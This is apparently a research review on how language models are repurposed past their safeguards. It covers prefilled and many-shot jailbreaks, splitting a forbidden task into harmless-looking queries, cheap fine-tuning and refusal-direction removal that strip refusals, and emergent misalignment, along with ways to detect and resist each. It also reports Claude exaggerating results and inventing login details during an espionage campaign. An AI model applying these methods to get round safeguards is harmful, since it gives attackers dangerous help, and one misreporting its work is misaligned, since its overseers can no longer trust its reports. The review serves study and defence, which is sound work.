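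These success rates are for older models, which both companies have since replaced several times. The two explanations are still in use, but they remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could not inspect how either company trained its models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the explanation prominent but says the specific reasons for these failures are not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation. It tested combinations of attack techniques that a model can resist individually, on the theory that the combination would fall outside what its safety training covered.

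### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Safety training may also change too little of the answer. According to Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, it mainly affects the first few tokens. If $x$ is a harmful request and $h$ a harmful answer with first token $h_1$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

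where $h_{>1}$ is everything after the first token. Safety training can make the whole answer very unlikely by pushing the first factor close to 0, even if the second stays close to 1. If anything then gets the model past the first token, the rest is likely to follow.

Qi and colleagues tested how the opening words of an answer affect its safety, using versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with about seven billion parameters. Without safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A few words of refusal were therefore almost enough to make a model without safety training look safe. The researchers also compared the probabilities that models with and without safety training gave to each token in a harmful answer,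 and found by far the largest differences in the first few tokens.

They then reversed the test by giving the safety-trained Llama 2 the opening of a harmful answer to complete. Finally, they trained this model further on 256 examples, many of which had answers that began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. The table shows the share of requests that produced harmful answers before and after this extra training.

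| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied randomness settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The result for five tokens is the most informative, because someone who supplies 40 has already written part of the harmful answer. The extra training hardly affected the model's general usefulness: its share of wins in a standard comparison with an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Attacks using optimised text still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests, so shallow training explains only part of the problem.

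An ordinary chat window doesn't let an attacker write the start of the model's answer. Anyone running an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) can do this, and Anthropic's API allowed it in 2024. Chat users have to get the same effect through their request, which is how the enthusiastic opening works.

The models in these experiments are old and small. Researchers still describe current safety training as shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) does so too, but it cites Qi and colleagues for the claim. Its own method trains a model to assess a request and make an explicit decision before answering. The trained model then differs most from the untrained model around that decision, not in a standard refusal phrase.

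### Many examples in one prompt

A prompt can also include examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil and colleagues (2024) filled long prompts with invented dialogues in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then ended with the question they wanted answered. They tested up to 256 examples on models including Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now outdated. Earlier models couldn't process prompts long enough to hold that many examples.

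The mechanism is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. This fits Genewein and colleagues' view that a model uses its prompt as evidence about what kind of text it is processing. Examples of a compliant assistant are evidence against what the model learned in safety training, and this evidence is weak when there are only a few examples but strong when there are hundreds.

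Anil and colleagues found that the effect follows a power law. In its simplest form, if $p$ is the probability of the harmful answer and $n$ the number of examples,

$$-\log p = C\, n^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants that depend on the model and the task. Take $C = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ as an illustration. One example gives the answer a probability of 0.03%, 16 examples give it 14%, and 256 give it 61%. An attack that looks hopeless with a handful of examples can therefore succeed with hundreds. In this illustration, safety training that doubled $C$ would force the attacker to use four times as many examples, but would not stop the attack.

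Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, an article about the research, adds that learning from examples follows the same kind of law on harmless tasks. The attack is therefore hard to prevent by changing the model, because a developer who weakened this learning in general would also make the model worse at picking up a customer's preferred format. The attack is a clear case of repurposing because the examples answer other questions, so the model still has to produce the final answer itself.

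### How hard jailbreaks are now

The best recent measurements come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025. It covers tests in which experts tried to find universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work across many harmful requests to the same model. They found one for every system they tested, but the time this took varied enormously. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team (its group of simulated attackers), also describes this variation in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

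| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| The same system, different subjects | about 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent systems from different providers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The testers in the ten-minute case (first row) used a weakness that was already public, while the later system required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would take far longer to develop one, but a novice could instead use a published, working attack that the provider has not yet blocked.

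More capable models were not much safer. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks. Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies deliberately protecting particular subjects, with measures such as extra training and separate classifiers that check conversations. This helps explain why a model can resist experts for hours on biology while people on social media easily get it to write something offensive.

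Results from 2026 show the same mixture of progress and failure. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that these included tasks in which the model acts as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. Comparing this result with the earlier seven-hour test doesn't show whether safeguards have improved, because the two tests covered different subjects.

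Time may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate the work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's team using its own algorithm to send thousands of prompts to an unnamed system until it stopped refusing. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

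OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Astra's system card, a published safety report, OpenAI also claims greater resistance in longer interactions.

These are the company's own tests. A refusal rate measures how often a model resists a given collection of attacks, while the institute measures how many hours its experts need to find an attack that works. The two can diverge widely. Claude v1.3, for example, refused every role-play request, but at least one other method succeeded every time.

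### Whether the answers are any use

A high success rate may exaggerate the danger if the answers are vague or wrong. Wei and colleagues counted any reply on the right subject as a success without scoring its accuracy, so instructions with one essential mistake would count the same as correct ones. They do say the answers often appeared informative.

Some jailbreaks clearly reduce the model's ability. When Wei and colleagues wrote requests in ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with another, 62% of GPT-4's replies and 91% of Claude's were unclear. The code made the requests hard for the models to understand, as well as disguising them from safety training. Strict rules about wording could also make a correct answer harder to write, even when the model understands the question.

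The UK AI Security Institute reports a much smaller loss. The universal jailbreaks it found reliably extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This is good evidence that an expert can bypass refusals and preserve the model's ability, but weaker evidence about jailbreaks in general, because in at least some comparisons the institute kept working until an attack reached that accuracy. A typical prompt copied from social media may do much worse.

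Harmless subjects allow a cleaner measurement. A developer can train a model to refuse school mathematics, for instance, where answers are easy to check. The loss of ability is then

$$A(\text{before refusal training}) - A(\text{jailbroken})$$

where $A$ is the share of all questions answered correctly. If the model scored 90% before the training and a jailbreak got it to answer every question but only 45% correctly, a success rate of 100% would hide the loss of half its ability. Even a correct answer may not help everyone, as the institute points out, because a novice may be unable to use it.

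### Tasks split into acceptable pieces

An attacker can also avoid refusal by splitting a forbidden task into separate questions that don't mention it. Someone who wants to forge a train ticket could ask about typefaces, printing on card and barcodes. Each answer has many legitimate uses, so giving all three does not obviously break a rule.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that relied partly on this method. It attributed the campaign to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had Claude do most of the technical work in attacks on about thirty organisations, a few of which succeeded. It broke the work into small tasks that looked routine and told Claude that it was testing defences for a security company. The false story was an ordinary jailbreak, while splitting the work kept individual requests from revealing the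 overall purpose. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or invented login details, so the attackers had to check its answers.

In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) automated the splitting of tasks with a method they call capability laundering. The attacker gives the whole task to a weaker model that runs on their own computer and has had its refusals removed. When this model can't complete a step, it queries a stronger commercial model for the missing piece, such as a calculation or a short routine. The stronger model receives each query without the earlier ones. The local model then combines the answers.

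The local model serves as both the input map and the output map, and it is far more capable than the simple maps in the image experiments. Because it might complete the task alone, the researchers measured the commercial model's contribution by giving the local model the same software with and without permission to query the commercial model.

They used hacking exercises from CyBench, a collection of competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses known flaws in real software. They counted only exercises that the commercial model could solve but refused under a strict added policy, and that the local model failed in three attempts without help. The table shows how many of these the local model then solved with help, again within three attempts.

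| Local model | CyBench, help from GPT-5.5 | CyBench, help from Claude Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, help from GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, help from Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

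The percentages make the practical gain look larger than it was. On BountyBench, Gemma-4-31B solved 14 of 43 exercises alone and three more with GPT-5.5's help. Chance may also account for some of the successes. A model that solves an exercise in 20% of attempts has about a 51% chance of failing three times, then about a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three more attempts without any help. Running the local model alone on the same exercises again would have shown how much chance contributed. Muse-Glimmer-30B failed every exercise on BountyBench, which suggests that lucky successes were not common there.

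The refusals in these tests are also partly artificial, because the researchers added the strict policy to each request themselves. Without it, and with the providers' normal safeguards in place, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 solved the same exercises when asked directly, so a real attacker would have had no reason to split them up. The results therefore do not show that splitting defeats the providers' own refusals. Russinovich and colleagues regard the added policy as making their test more demanding, which is true of the individual questions.

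Their biology test is more relevant on that point, because GPT-5.5 blocked nearly all the direct requests. The researchers gave Gemma-4-31B eight tasks from a hypothetical plan for a biological attack and had Grok-4.3 grade the answers out of 100 using an expert's criteria. Gemma averaged 62.3 alone and 75.3 with the additional software, which also gave it information about the grading criteria. With help from GPT-5.5, the average rose to 83.1. GPT-5.5 helped most with general laboratory knowledge and least with the steps closest to using a weapon, where its safeguards blocked many of the questions. The scores measure written answers, and the researchers warn that a better score may not mean greater ability in the real world.

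The local model also has to send useful questions. In one exercise, Gemma-4-31B needed three questions to reach a solution with either commercial model. Muse-Glimmer-30B, which is almost the same size, sent Opus between 18 and 27 questions in each of three attempts and failed every time. It kept sending Opus requests to read files that only Muse could open.

Better open-weight models should make fewer such mistakes, use each answer more effectively, and need less help. With Gemma-4-31B, GPT-5.5 could make a difference on only 14 CyBench exercises, compared with 21 for a smaller model from the same family. As local models improve, attackers may depend less on splitting tasks between models, in which case commercial models' refusals will provide less protection.

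## Fine-tuning misuse and edited weights

Capability laundering needs a local model without refusals, which somebody has to make by changing a model's weights. Such changes count as repurposing only if they release an ability the model already had. Many are so small that they seem only to release existing abilities. Others add something new, and it can be hard to tell which kind a change is.

### Ways to change a finished model

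Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples. For a chatbot, each example consists of a system prompt $s_i$, a user's request $u_i$ and the answer $a_i$ that the model should learn to give. If $\theta$ stands for the existing weights, the training looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

This is the kind of loss that guided the search for adversarial programs, but here the weights change instead of the input.

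Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. For one grid of weights $W$, the result is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow grid and $A$ a short, wide one. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. The smallest possible adapter, with rank 1, consists of one column and one row, or 8,192 numbers.

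In direct weight editing, someone works out which part of the model's computation produces a behaviour and changes the weights with a formula rather than by gradient descent.

Anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can use any of these methods. A customer of a closed model can only submit examples to a fine-tuning service, if the provider offers one.

### Safety training undone by ten examples

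In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on small sets of harmful requests and answers. They then tested the models on 330 other requests from 11 categories that the models' developers prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the share of replies that scored 5.

| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
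|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples cost less than 20 cents through OpenAI's service, and with Llama 2 it adjusted the weights only five times. Ten examples cannot contain the answers to 330 different requests, so the models must have learned most of what they wrote during their original training. The scores do not measure whether the answers were correct.

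Harmless training data also weakened refusals. Training on two widely used collections of ordinary instructions raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from about 5% to 31.8% with one and 23.9% with the other, and Llama 2's from under 1% to 16.1% and 12.1%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have partly forgotten their safety training, or that training to be helpful may work against it. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot for school pupils could weaken its refusals by accident.

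Both models are now obsolete, but newer open-weight models have the same weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove than those on closed models. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reduced refusals to nearly zero in gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, without reducing its general ability. Removing safeguards can be cheap even for large models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers used adapters to undo the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for under 200 dollars.

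*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting the release of weights misses the underlying problem, because any provider that offers fine-tuning has the same weakness. It also points out that removing safeguards takes too little computation to count as a significant modification under any rule based on computing power. However, its evidence for closed models is the older GPT-3.5 Turbo result, which can't show how well the checks on today's fine-tuning services work. Providers can also change those checks or withdraw a customer's model, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

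### Wrappers over intact abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what fine-tuning does inside small models, using tasks simple enough to trace. In one experiment, a model learned mainly to count how often the letter "a" occurred in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings in which "b" always occurred exactly once more than "a".

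The model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper, because it changes the result of an ability without changing the ability itself. When they deleted five to 15 neurons, the model went back to counting "a", and its accuracy at counting "b" fell. A simple classifier could also read the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned model's inner layers. In a related model, fine-tuning with larger adjustments on strings without this regularity did change the old mechanism.

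The researchers repeated the test with models that wrote short stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. One fine-tuned model included twists in 12% of its stories before this retraining and in 56% after 30 steps. A model that had never encountered twists also started at 12% but reached only 31%. After 3,000 steps, the fine-tuned model was at 75% and the other at 81%, so a model can also learn an ability it never had, but more slowly.

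All but one of the percentages in this test are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 16 stories. If so, the difference after 30 steps is nine stories against five. The training losses are better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, the loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the models without the ability never reached.

### Refusal as a direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found something similar in much larger models. They examined 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the feature vectors (which language-model researchers usually call activations) for harmful requests and for harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, $r$.

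To remove this direction from a feature vector $x$, they calculated

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to a length of 1. The product $\hat{r} \cdot x$ measures how far $x$ points in that direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. Suppose $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a harmful request produces $x = (2, 1)$. Then $\hat{r} \cdot x = 2$ and $x' = (0.8, -0.6)$. A harmless request that produced $(0.8, -0.6)$ to begin with would stay the same, because it has nothing to subtract. Later layers would then receive the same numbers for both requests and could not treat them differently.

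Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga because it could be dangerous. Editing the weights can make the removal permanent. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this cost less than five dollars in computing and required no examples of harmful answers.

The edit barely affected general ability. In the largest model from each of the five families tested, scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues think this may be because the test covers misinformation and conspiracy theories, which chat models often come close to refusing to discuss.

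A jailbreak can apparently act on the same mechanism. In one small model, a computer-generated text that bypassed refusals also suppressed the refusal direction, while random text of the same length did not. The researchers studied only one such text this way.

Some results do not fit the idea that one direction controls all refusals. The edited 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt, but with only 22.6% when it had the developer's default one. The edit therefore did not remove everything in the model that can produce refusals.

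Later research also disputes the idea. *Minionese* (2026), a study of language-model safety in many languages, summarises two objections. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that they had different directions, but that adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. Removing a direction also left other components of refusal in place.

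Although refusal has several parts, removing one direction can still disable enough of them to make a model answer most harmful requests. The model answers using knowledge it had before the edit.

### Narrow training that changes unrelated answers

Fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that the training examples don't contain. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, to write insecure code. Afterwards it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

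In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with other kinds of training data and in models without safety training. Those models have no learned refusals to lose, so removing a safety wrapper cannot fully explain the effect.

However, the malicious behaviour seems to be built from things the model learned earlier. Wang and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that fine-tuning had strengthened several features associated with bad characters. A "toxic persona" feature had the most effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual features in a normal model, without fine-tuning, caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. Adjusting features in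 misaligned models returned the models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

Two further results support this explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Very small changes to the weights can also cause emergent misalignment. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), earlier researchers produced it with a rank-1 adapter. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that, in a 32-billion-parameter model, the share of misaligned answers among coherent prose fell from 15.8% to 3.1% as adapters became larger. A tiny adapter has little room to store a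 new personality, so it probably uses one the model can already imitate. A larger one may have room to learn the narrow task without relying on that personality.

A model can be capable of a behaviour without tending towards it. GPT-4o could presumably already write a villain's lines if a user asked for them, but fine-tuning gave it a new tendency to answer ordinary questions in that way. In this sense the training created new behaviour, even if it relied on an existing capability.

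The effect is also less reliable than the first reports might suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with over 200 billion parameters. Stopping training earlier avoided the effect in most cases and kept more than 90% of the performance on the intended task. Size cannot be the only cause, since *Transplanting* found a strong effect at 32 billion parameters but almost none in two smaller models. Training data and tests differ between these studies, so the effect may not begin at a single size.

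Wang and colleagues restored normal answers in misaligned models with a few hundred harmless examples. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning hid the misalignment from general tests, while the models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the same results less pessimistically, noting that the repairs also made misbehaviour on those prompts less frequent. Harmless fine-tuning may therefore partly cover the learned behaviour instead of removing it, just as safety training can.

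### OpenAI's worst-case test

An attacker might also use fine-tuning to teach a model new dangerous skills. To estimate how dangerous gpt-oss could become, OpenAI used its own training methods before release to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an expert attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

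The biology scores rose considerably. On a test of long answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version remained below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had added training material for this skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains to the loss of refusals and to the web browser they gave the model.

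The original model had not refused the hacking test questions, so there were no refusals to remove. Training improved its results on professional-level competition puzzles by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every version scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The failures usually came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

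The study therefore gives stronger evidence that fine-tuning can elicit existing abilities than that it can teach new ones. Fine-tuning made a large difference where refusals had hidden an ability, but a much smaller one where the ability was missing, despite the large budget. The researchers acknowledge that their training data were limited and that better software around the model might have achieved more, so their failure to teach a skill doesn't prove that a determined attacker couldn't.

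On nearly all of OpenAI's tests, the altered gpt-oss scored no higher than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group agreed that gpt-oss did not reach that level either. OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, although it arranged some biology tests with an outside organisation, SecureBio. The conclusion applies only to one model from August 2025, not to stronger open-weight models.

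### Models that resist tampering

A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can add its own safety examples to a customer's data. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed 100 examples of refusals with 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without the refusals and 1.8% before fine-tuning. Someone training an open-weight model can leave the refusals out.

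Developers have therefore tried to build resistance into the weights before release. One method, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its feature vectors when it processes dangerous material, while keeping them unchanged for ordinary text. Such methods have mostly failed against further training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that a few hundred training steps or fewer can consistently undo existing techniques. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found only two published methods with publicly available models that offered some resistance, and concludes that harmful fine-tuning could defeat newer methods too. The title of a May 2026 paper, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, suggests that little had changed by then.

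O'Brien and colleagues tried removing dangerous material before training instead. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they filtered out documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed between 8% and 9% of all documents, including much harmless biology, without a noticeable loss of general ability. Running a more selective filter, which added a small classifier, took less than 1% as much computation as training.

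The researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, which took around 17 hours on two graphics processors. They did the same to models that had learned the material and then undergone circuit breaking, so that they could compare absent knowledge with hidden knowledge.

| Attack | Knowledge hidden by circuit breaking | Knowledge filtered out before training |
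|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text | Protection soon failed | Knowledge did not return |
| Fine-tuning on the removed subject | Protection failed much sooner | Substantial resistance up to 10,000 steps |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Protection held | Model used the answer |
| Fine-tuning, with the answer in the prompt | Protection failed | Protection failed |

Filtering resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the methods applied after training. If fine-tuning on harmless text restores knowledge, that knowledge must still have been in the weights, because the text did not contain it. The table's first row is therefore the clearest evidence that circuit breaking hid the knowledge and filtering kept it out.

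The tests used multiple-choice questions, so scores can overstate a model's knowledge. On the original questions, always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without access to the others.

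The attack's 300 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more. They think good training data may be harder to obtain than computing time, since the benchmark used in their attack, including its documents and questions, cost more than $200,000 to create. The experiments also covered only fairly small models without chat training, so larger models may not show the same resistance.

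Filtering training data may keep a model from learning facts but not tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were not consistently harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without precise knowledge.

Partial filtering may not be enough even to keep facts out of a model. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. This may be because half of a large collection still contains most of its facts.

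### A graded test

The comparisons with models that never had an ability suggest a way to place fine-tuning on a scale between elicitation and teaching. For a chosen level of performance on new test questions, calculate

$$\rho = \frac{\text{cost of reaching that level from the deployed model}}{\text{cost of reaching it from a similar model without the ability}}$$

The training required can be measured in examples or computation. The deployed model already had nearly everything it needed for the task if $\rho$ is close to 0, while a value close to 1 means the training had to teach almost all of it.

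In the counting experiments of Jain and colleagues, a model without the ability needed about 4,500 steps to learn it. Models whose fine-tuning had built closely on that ability recovered it in 100 to 1,000 steps, a $\rho$ of roughly 0.02 to 0.2. With the wrapper that added one, recovery took about 3,000 steps, a $\rho$ of about 0.7. For the biology knowledge that circuit breaking had hidden, the results imply a $\rho$ below 0.1.

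The wrapper's high value is puzzling, because deleting at most 15 neurons could also restore the ability. Only a small change was needed, but gradient descent took a long time to find one. Researchers therefore need to measure how much information the change contains separately from how much work it takes to find.

The refusal edit alters weights in every layer, but a single direction determines all the changes. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, that direction consists of 8,192 numbers, which take up about 16 kilobytes, compared with about 140 gigabytes for the model. The number of altered weights is therefore a poor measure of how much information the edit requires.

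*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) offers a more exact measure, the length of the shortest program that makes a given model reach a target score. For mathematics, translation and following instructions, it found that programs of a few kilobytes could be enough to adapt a model after its initial training. At intermediate stages of training, strong results often required megabytes or even gigabytes. After the later training that turns a model into an assistant, less than a kilobyte could be enough. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) instead measures how many bits of useful information fine-tuning stores in the weights.

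Nobody can calculate the shortest program exactly, so researchers can only report the shortest one they have found. A short program that works on new questions is good evidence that the model already had the ability. If researchers find only long programs, the model may lack the ability, or they may have missed a shorter one.

Calculating $\rho$ also requires a similar model that lacks the ability. O'Brien and colleagues have published matching filtered and unfiltered models, so others can make the comparison on the team's biology questions. Building such a counterpart for a leading commercial model would mean repeating most of its training, so the denominator of $\rho$ will usually be an estimate.

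## Detecting repurposing

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which an auditor can examine. Most other repurposing methods leave the model unchanged, so a defender has to look for traces in the inputs, the outputs or the computation in between.

| Route | What a defender could observe | What stays normal |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial program | Strange inputs that all contain the same pattern | Weights |
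| Off-topic use of a chatbot | The text of the request and the reply | Weights |
| Jailbreak | Forbidden content in the reply, repeated attempts | Weights |
| Instructions planted in outside text | A shift in the model's activations, unexpected use of tools | Weights, the user's own request |
| Fine-tuning or weight editing | Training examples, changed weights, changed answers | Later inputs |
| Second task computed from the outputs | What the operator stores and does with the outputs | Inputs, weights and the model's answers |

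In the last case, the content of the queries may not reveal the repurposing. Ghorbel and colleagues point out that an operator who uses SnatchML may leave the input unaltered to avoid detection. The same photograph can be used to recognise an emotion or identify a person, so nobody can tell from the photograph which of the two the operator wants.

### Why backdoor scanners look for the wrong thing

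Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner from 2019, looks for a planted shortcut to one label. For each label $c$, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to every image:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\ \text{average of } L\big(F((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta),\, c\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

The loss $L$ is low when the model assigns the label $c$ to stamped images, and $\lVert m\rVert_1$ measures the size of the patch. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the scanner reports a likely backdoor.

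Someone who repurposes a clean model plants no such shortcut. The adversarial program that counted squares filled nearly the whole image, had to produce ten different labels, and was part of the input rather than the model. If repurposing leaves $F$ unchanged, any test of $F$ alone must give the same result before and after. A positive result would also be weak evidence of repurposing, since Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors in every normally trained model they examined.

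### Inputs that are too similar

An adversarial program is easier to find by comparing queries. If two images contain the same program $P$, subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$X_1 - X_2 = (\tilde{X}_1 + P) - (\tilde{X}_2 + P) = \tilde{X}_1 - \tilde{X}_2$$

In the counting task, two inputs differ only in the small central picture, whereas two unrelated photographs would differ almost everywhere. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* applies this general idea by comparing each query to a service with earlier ones. The queries an attacker sends while fitting a program should be the easiest to notice.

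The rate of false alarms depends on the service's customers. Like an attacker, a fixed security camera sends thousands of nearly identical pictures, and so does a shop that photographs every product on the same white table. A threshold that suits a holiday photo service could block both the camera and the shop. An attacker who has fitted the program on their own copy of the model avoids sending the most conspicuous queries, but the finished program still appears in every image they submit.

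### Off-topic classifiers

A chatbot's system prompt describes what the application is for, so a classifier can compare each message with that description. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes such a classifier, built for Singapore's Government Technology Agency. A deployer has no real customer messages before launch, so the researchers had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and messages, half of them on topic and half off. They tested several methods on 17,201 pairs held out from training.

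| Method | Off-topic messages caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier that processes both texts together | 99% | 99% |
| Trained classifier that processes them separately | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the message | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to refuse off-topic requests | 97% | 94% |
| Similarity score without further training | 42% | 97% |

Assuming half of the test messages were off-topic, the best classifier wrongly flagged about 1% of legitimate messages, compared with about 6% for GPT-4o with an instruction to refuse off-topic messages. The classifier's main advantage over a good instruction was therefore turning away fewer legitimate customers.

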